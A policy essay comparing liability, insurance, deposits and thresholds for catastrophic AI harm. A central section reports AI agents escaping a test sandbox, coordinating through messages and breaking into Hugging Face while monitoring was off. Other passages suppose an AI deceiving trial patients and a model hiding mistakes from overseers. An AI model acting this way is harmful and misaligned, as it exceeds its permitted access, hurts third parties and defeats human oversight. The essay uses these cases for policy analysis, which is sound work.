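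The Act has worked well for small accidents. When families left the area around Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced them money for living expenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, and no American accident has used up the first layer of cover. But the damage from a large accident could exceed the Act's limit. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

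Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not have to insure against the worst accidents. Defenders such as the Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) argue that without the Act, compensation for victims would be slower, less predictable and possibly inadequate. Both sides can be right, since a law can help victims and still spare companies a cost.

Some defenders have denied there is any subsidy, because no accident has ever exceeded the limit. The economist Anthony Heyes answered in the magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

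The size of the subsidy is much harder to settle. One academic estimate went up to $33 million per reactor a year, and Heyes and a co-author cut it to about a tenth of that by correcting an error. Heyes trusted neither figure, because both studies inferred the risk from insurers' premiums. That method assumes insurers knew the true odds, but he believed there was "symmetric ignorance".

In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* put the subsidy from the cap at only about $600,000 per reactor a year. It also put the chance of a $500 billion accident at 3 in 100 million a year, which gives an expected loss of $15,000 a year, a fortieth of its subsidy estimate. Nobody can estimate the cap's value without the accident probability that made the cap necessary.

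The Act does more for compensation than for safety. An owner pays at most about $166 million per reactor after an accident, so cutting the chance of disaster by half a percentage point saves it only $0.8 million in expected premiums. The owner would also lose a very expensive plant, which is a stronger reason for care. Because every owner pays for anyone's accident, owners also have reason to watch one another, and after Three Mile Island they set up an institute that inspects member plants. But Heyes points out that the cap leaves the prevention of major accidents mostly to the government's safety regulator.

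Henson proposes a similar two-layer scheme for AI. With only about five leading developers, each would have to contribute $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, and the pool would cover 3% of a $500 billion catastrophe. AI also has no regulator with powers like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's to make up for the weaker incentive.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the harm we should expect from AI would come from catastrophes too large to compensate. He would therefore make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when their models cause a smaller, related harm. The victim would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, which courts normally reserve for outrageous conduct.

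His example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them instead of telling its supervisors. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and was lucky that it misbehaved on a small scale. Weil would calculate each patient's punitive damages, *S*, as

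S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

where

- N is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that nobody could ever collect
- C_P is this patient's ordinary compensation
- C_T is all the harm that the developer should expect to pay for in the ordinary way
- E_P measures how closely this kind of injury is tied to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%
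- E_A is the average of this measure over all the injuries that the developer can pay for.

If the $50 billion developer caused the $500 billion catastrophe, victims could never collect $450 billion of their losses. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, N is 1% of that $450 billion, or $4.5 billion. Suppose the model's ordinary harms total $90 million, and one patient lost $1 million. If the patient's injury is about as closely tied to the catastrophe as the average ordinary harm, the patient receives $50 million in punitive damages.

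The developer now has a reason to buy the $1 billion precaution. Cutting the chance of catastrophe to 0.5% lowers N by $2.25 billion. The precaution also saves the developer $0.25 billion in ordinary damages, so the total saving is $2.5 billion, which equals the precaution's value to society.

The formula's N still depends on a probability. Weil suggests that testers list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. A jury would choose a figure from the range that a reasonable person could have reached when the developer trained or released the model. For loss of control, that range might be enormous. If one expert says 1% and another says one in a million, the patient's punitive damages could be $50 million or $5,000. A near miss gives the court something observable to act on,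 but the jury must still estimate the probability that the regulator could not.

Very large risks also bring back the original problem of harms that the developer can't pay for. Weil gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, N is $80 billion, more than the developer owns.

American courts might not allow such awards. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the patient's punitive damages would be 50 times the compensation. Weil also concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that developers might eliminate the small warning incidents without doing much about the catastrophe, so he gives more weight to injuries closely tied to it. But if no smaller harm precedes the catastrophe,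 the developer never pays.

### How insurers treat AI

An insurer usually sets its prices from past losses. If 1 in 100 similar firms loses $1 million each year, a premium of $10,000 plus a margin is enough. An insurer with 1,000 such customers expects to pay $10 million a year, and will rarely pay more than $20 million if their losses are unconnected. If all 1,000 rely on the same AI model, and it fails for everyone at once in one year out of 100, the average is the same, but the insurer owes $1 billion in that year and nothing in the others. AI is difficult to insure both because there are few past losses to learn from and because one fault can hit many customers together.

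An insurer can still sell cover without good data if it limits the payout, charges more to allow for the uncertainty and requires precautions it can inspect. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI tool performs badly. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that insurers have piloted cover for false statements by chatbots. Such losses are small, and the people who suffer them are fairly easy to identify.

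Other insurers have moved to exclude AI from their policies. By November 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had reportedly asked American regulators for permission to do so, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). Exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

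Many policies do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputed claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, thinks a broad exclusion could also cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this, because her company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to set prices.

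American insurers also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides other cover for them. Nothing equivalent exists for AI. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks in 2025, which is 0.06% of $500 billion.

A government could make insurance compulsory. In a talk described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposes that the required coverage rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator could apply that rule using test results, without estimating the probability of harm. But a developer that found no willing insurer could not release its model, so insurers would in effect decide which models reached the public. Voeneky and Schmidt also warn that an earlier attempt to require insurance for biotechnology failed because neither the regulator nor the insurance industry put it into practice.

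### Deposits against future harm

A deposit needs no insurer, because the company hands over the money before it acts. Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed environmental assurance bonds in 1990, in *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management*. Before starting a project with uncertain effects, a company would deposit enough money to cover the worst damage that experts thought the project might do. The deposit would earn interest, and the company would get it back once it had shown that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared. Otherwise, the authorities would spend the deposit on repairs and compensation.

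Suppose a company must post a $200 million bond to cover the worst damage its mine could do, and it could earn four percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere. The bond then costs it $8 million a year. If the company pays for research showing that the mine could do at most $50 million of damage, it gets back $150 million and saves $6 million a year. The company has the burden of proof and a financial reason to research the possible damage, which ordinary liability often fails to provide.

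Setting a bond requires an estimate of the worst-case harm but not of its probability, so bonds suit deep uncertainty well when developers can afford to cover the worst case. At 4% interest, a $500 billion bond would cost a developer $20 billion a year, if it could borrow the money at all. Requiring a bond for catastrophic AI risks would therefore amount to a ban.

Voeneky and Schmidt propose a smaller deposit for high-risk AI. A commission of independent experts would set the amount before the product went on sale and review it regularly, perhaps every year. The company would have to monitor the product and report what it found. If the product did no harm for perhaps five to ten years, the company would get its money back. Each company's deposit would cover only its own products, so careful companies would not pay for harm caused by careless ones.

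Voeneky and Schmidt's formula makes the deposit proportional to the loss a company could not cover, weighted by its probability. In the simplest version, a 1% chance of leaving $450 billion unpaid would require a deposit of $4.5 billion. A large developer could afford that, but the deposit would pay only 1% of the unpaid claims if the catastrophe happened. Setting the deposit also requires an estimate of the probability. Where experts disagree, Voeneky and Schmidt would give more weight to those whose past estimates were more accurate, but for loss of control there are no past estimates to check.

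### International compensation funds

Some international agreements pool money for accidents that one company cannot pay for. When a tanker spills oil, its owner pays up to a limit, and international funds can then pay more, using money from companies that receive oil by sea. A nuclear convention supplements compensation with contributions from its member countries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that these would add about $57 million for an American accident, less than a thousandth of the damage from Fukushima.

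An AI fund could help people who know an AI system hurt them but cannot tell whose it was. It would do little to prevent harm if careful and careless developers paid the same levy. Tran doubts that rival governments would agree on one, and asks why the public should underwrite private AI risks when AI's benefits may not be shared as widely as those of vaccines.

### When nobody is left to sue

If an AI system killed everyone, there would be nobody left to compensate and no court to hear the case. A developer's expected damages from human extinction are therefore zero under any liability rule. Its executives would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but only if they believe the danger is real. An executive who puts the chance at one in a million might accept that risk for a large profit.

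A catastrophe that left survivors could still destroy the means of paying them. Insurers keep much of their money in bonds and shares, which would lose value if the economy collapsed. A pool of AI developers could fail if customers abandoned all of them after one company's disaster. Even a deposit would be useful only if a government survived to distribute it and there were still goods to buy.

A payment can influence how a developer acts on the risk of extinction only if it falls due before the extinction would happen. Lawmakers could require a $1 billion deposit for every model above a capability threshold, without claiming that the figure measured the risk. Developers would then have a reason to build fewer such models, or to keep new models below the threshold. But a developer that expected a model to earn $20 billion would pay the deposit and release the model anyway.

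## Which rules fit which frontier AI harms

No payment can deter a developer from causing human extinction, but frontier models could also cause smaller harms. A rule that is useless against one kind of harm may work well against another. Four cases show the differences: a model that helps someone make a pathogen, an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test, an unreleased model that helps build its successor, and a slow social harm with no single cause.

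### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

Suppose a developer releases a model with safeguards that a determined user can bypass, and a person with little training uses it to make a dangerous virus.

Staged licensing, with the burden of proof on the developer, best fits the risk that a model will help novices make biological weapons. A regulator can test for this before release and, if the model does help, restrict it to vetted laboratories until the developer shows that its safeguards work. A ban on biological weapons tools adds little, because general-purpose models aren't sold as weapons. Withdrawing a model after release would not remove instructions that users already have. Strict liability takes effect only after people have died, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. It might also be hard to prove that one model caused the harm if the attacker had consulted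 several models, a textbook and a former colleague.

A licence does not stop a group from downloading an equally capable model published abroad. Anthropic's June framework therefore also recommends that governments invest in disease surveillance, stockpiles and emergency response, which would help whichever model the attacker used. None of the five kinds of rule provides these defences, which take years to build.

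### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second kind of harm has already happened. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Many of the experts Bailey (2026) consulted for *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* had assumed a foreign government was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in.

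OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing how well several models could hack, using a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and reduced safeguards. The most active was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on this model reached the internet, searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, where they obtained passwords and some private data. Agents that should have worked separately left one another messages and divided up the work. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack, while others refused on ethical grounds.

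OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these observations were, and the tests resumed after repairs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in. The company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

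State law arguably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the incident demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the hack met each of those conditions is debatable. A California official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI, which had opposed the California law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

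The five kinds of rule would have had very different results. The main American ban on hacking covers only intentional hacking, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. A ban on running such tests without monitoring would have been easier to enforce, because an inspector who visited in June could have found the monitoring switched off without having to predict what the agents would do.

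Putting the burden of proof on OpenAI might not have been enough. The company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. A regulator who accepted those tests as proof would have let the evaluation go ahead.

A licence that applied only at release would not have covered the incident. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. The version of a model that customers use might therefore pass a release test while the version that staff use is dangerous.

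OpenAI could stop its agents once it noticed them, so a shutdown requirement would have helped only alongside monitoring. The company has since adopted a rule that combines the two. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the activity to continue.

Strict liability suits the Hugging Face break-in well, because the damage was limited and OpenAI can pay for it. Hugging Face could recover its costs without showing what a careful developer would have done. After the break-in, Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* called for courts to treat advanced AI like blasting or storing explosives. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not have applied, because the damage was far below its thresholds.

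Under negligence, the first victim of a new kind of accident has the weakest claim, because the developer can say that nobody could have foreseen it. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* suggests that later victims may have stronger claims. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that its models got into the systems of three organisations during tests. Another developer could hardly claim now that a similar incident was unforeseeable.

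Any claim for damages would depend on knowing whose agents caused the harm. OpenAI told Hugging Face whose they were. With a less candid developer, the victim might still be blaming a foreign government.

### An unreleased model that builds its successor

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A model doing such work could have an unnoticed flaw, such as a tendency to hide its mistakes. If that model writes the tests for the next one, it may reward the same tendency, which could make the next model harder to examine.

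Strict liability offers little protection against harms that begin with a developer's internal use of a model. Nobody outside the company has a claim until something goes wrong, perhaps two or three models later, and by then the damage may be too large for the company to pay for. Requiring a licence for release also comes too late. The useful rules apply inside the company. Lawmakers could forbid developers to let a model alter its own monitoring, or require them to wait and show test results before using a new model for research.

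A reversibility requirement could make the developer keep earlier models and enough skilled staff to resume work from them. That would help if the flaw first appeared in the latest model. If the flaw had been present for several generations, the developer would have to go back further and might not know how far.

Regulators cannot enforce any of these rules unless they can see what happens inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The information also has to reach officials who can act on it. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict officials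 from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, since the federal government would usually have to be the one to respond.

### Slow harm with many causes

Over ten years, students might come to rely on chatbots from several companies and get worse at reasoning without them. No single release would cause the decline, and most of the students would like the products.

If chatbots weakened students' education, no student could win a claim for damages, because none could prove that a particular chatbot was responsible. Each would have used several, and a phone, a change of school or perhaps a bad teacher could also explain the harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would count scattered deaths but not lost education. A staged trial would also miss most of the problem, since some effects appear only when nearly everyone uses the technology, as with antibiotic resistance.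 Requiring developers to prove in advance that their chatbots would not weaken education over a decade would in effect ban chatbots.

Narrow bans can still help, such as a ban on designs that exploit children's loneliness to keep them talking. Requiring that AI adoption be reversible might help more. For example, if some schools kept teaching without AI, others could go back to teaching that way, and researchers would have a comparison group.

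If the government could compare schools that used chatbots heavily with similar schools that did not, it might not need an alternative to risk quantification. If reasoning scores fell by 6% in the first group and by 2% in the second, officials could estimate the harm and weigh it against the benefits. Wildavsky's trial and error is also more promising here than in the other cases, because people would survive the error and have time to correct it. Officials would have to start collecting data before every school had adopted chatbots.

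### How the rules compare

| Rule | Acts before the harm? | Reaches internal use? | Needs a traceable cause? | Works if the developer cannot pay? | Binds open-weight and foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-based ban | Yes, if inspectors can check conduct | Yes, if it covers conduct inside the company | No | Yes, if officials can order a halt | Open-weight: only before publication. Foreign: only if they operate or sell locally |
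| Burden of proof on the developer | Yes | Only if the evidence is due before internal use | No | Yes | As for a ban |
| Staged licence | Yes | Only if it has a gate for internal use | No | Yes | As for a ban |
| Reversibility requirement | It limits harm more than it prevents it | Yes | No, but someone must notice the harm | Yes, if stopping needs no money | Open-weight: they cannot recall copies. Foreign: as for a ban |
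| Strict liability | Only through the fear of paying | Yes, once outsiders are hurt | Yes | No | On paper, yes. In practice, only if a court can reach their assets |

Every rule is weakest in the last column. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply to developers based anywhere if a resident of the state suffered the harm or anyone used the model there. But a victim who won damages against a company with no American assets would have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

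Governments have more power over a foreign company that wants to sell in their market, because they can shut it out, but they have little power over a foreign open-weight model that anyone can download for free. They could forbid local cloud companies to host the model, but people could still run it on their own machines. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law, told Mission Local that countless open models are already available and that many come from overseas.

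Blocking such models would also take a tool away from defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it first tried models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but their safeguards blocked it from analysing real attack code. Bailey reports that Hugging Face instead used its own hardware to run GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Why liability and regulation work better together

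Strict liability has advantages the other rules lack, even though it looks like the worst rule in the table. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares it with safety regulation on four points. Two favour liability, because companies usually know more about their own risks than officials do, and courts have to act only when someone is hurt, whereas regulators must supervise everyone. Regulation is better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit. Most dangerous activities have some features that favour liability and some that favour regulation, so Shavell concluded that governments should often use both.

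A second article from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, analysed how to combine the two. An invented example illustrates its main result. Suppose two developers run dangerous tests that have a 5% chance of causing an accident without containment. Basic containment costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 2%, while strict containment costs $50 million and cuts it to 1%. An accident at the small developer would do $1 billion of damage, but the company has only $100 million. An accident at the large developer would do $10 billion of damage, which the company could pay for. The regulator cannot tell which developer could do more harm, so it must set one standard for both.

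| Rule | Small developer chooses | Large developer chooses | Cost of containment plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | None | Strict | $200 million |
| Basic containment required, no liability | Basic | Basic | $240 million |
| Strict containment required, no liability | Strict | Strict | $210 million |
| Basic containment required, with liability | Basic | Strict | $180 million |

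Under liability alone, the small developer skips containment because it expects to lose only $5 million. Under regulation alone, the regulator should require strict containment, which is wasteful for the small developer. With both rules, the regulator can set the lower standard, and the large developer will go beyond it for fear of damages.

The combination fails if meeting the standard protects a company from lawsuits, because the large developer would then stop at basic containment. Anthropic's framework avoids this because complying with the federal rules would give a developer neither immunity nor a presumption in its favour. California's law creates no new liability for harm, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would leave regulators' powers intact, so a state could have both.

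Shavell's four points suggest a different mix of liability and regulation for each case. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI knew far more about its sandbox than any official did and could pay for the damage, so the mix could rely largely on liability. A pathogen could cause more damage than any developer can pay for, which calls for regulation before release. Regulation also has to be the main safeguard where a model builds its successor, because there may be nobody to sue until it is too late. Every company would probably escape a lawsuit over slow social harm.

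One argument for liability is that a developer usually knows more than officials about the risks it creates. Deep uncertainty weakens that argument. The developer still knows more about its staff, computers and past accidents, but it may have no better idea than officials of how likely it is to lose control of its next model.

### Numbers that come back as triggers

All these rules can work without a probability, but lawmakers still need numbers to decide when they apply. In the state reporting laws, one category of incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The Future of Life Institute's bill sets its threshold at 100 deaths. Other thresholds are based on the number of operations a developer used to train a model: 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's framework, and 10²⁶ in California's law and the institute's bill.

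Counting deaths is reasonable for deciding who pays for a catastrophe, but it can miss the events that warn of one. The break-in killed nobody, yet OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Arnold and Llerena would have companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or show that safeguards failed, even if nobody was hurt.

A developer can count training operations before a model does any harm, but the count is only a proxy for what the model can do, and it is becoming unreliable. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A law that covered only models above 10²⁶ would have missed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of training operations had typically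 been too high, so outsiders could not have relied on them to tell which models a law covered.

The gap will widen if training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today and the number falls by two thirds each year. After one year a developer can reach it below the 10²⁶ line, and after three years below the 10²⁵ line. On LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller clusters might soon be enough. A reply noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

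Lowering the compute threshold draws the opposite complaint. David Sacks argued in November that a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold would burden smaller developers, and said it was about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figures suggest the gap is less than tenfold for many leading models. Anthropic's framework would also exempt developers with little revenue and research spending.

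OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. But the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

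Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest, so it might stay within the limit. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing.

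Models can also reach any fixed limit sooner than the people who set it expect. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, on a logarithmic scale, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. At the new rate, a limit that had seemed seven years away would be about one year away.

### Is a trigger easier to defend than a probability?

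A legislature that sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations need not claim that every model below it is safe, just as a voting age of 18 does not imply that every 17-year-old is unfit to vote. People can also find out when a threshold is wrong. Within a year of California's law taking effect, Kaplan's disclosure showed that capable models could fall below its threshold. No comparable evidence could show whether the right probability of extinction was 1% or one in a million.

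But the choice of a trigger can depend on an unstated risk estimate. The best reason to choose 10²⁶ over 10²⁵ is a belief that models between the two are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks those models are dangerous will reject the number for the same reason they would reject the forecast.

How much this matters depends on what the trigger sets off. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. A reporting duty that costs $20 million a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 0.004 percentage points. A delay that costs $10 billion a year has to lower it by at least two percentage points. Two advisers who put the yearly chance at 0.1% and 10% could both support the reporting duty if they thought it would cut that chance by a twentieth. They could not both support the delay, because the first adviser would oppose it even if it removed the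 danger completely. An adviser who put the chance at one in a million would oppose both measures.

A trigger is much easier to defend when it leads to a cheap duty that lawmakers can revise. Anthropic proposes that an agency review its thresholds every year, and expects that capability tests may have to replace counts of training operations. In California, the Department of Technology may advise the legislature on redefining which companies the law covers, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Lawmakers could also use training operations only to decide which developers must submit their models for testing, and use the test results to decide which models need costly safeguards or a halt. If the threshold were badly chosen, a developer whose model was just over it would then face an evaluation, which is a much smaller penalty than a ban.
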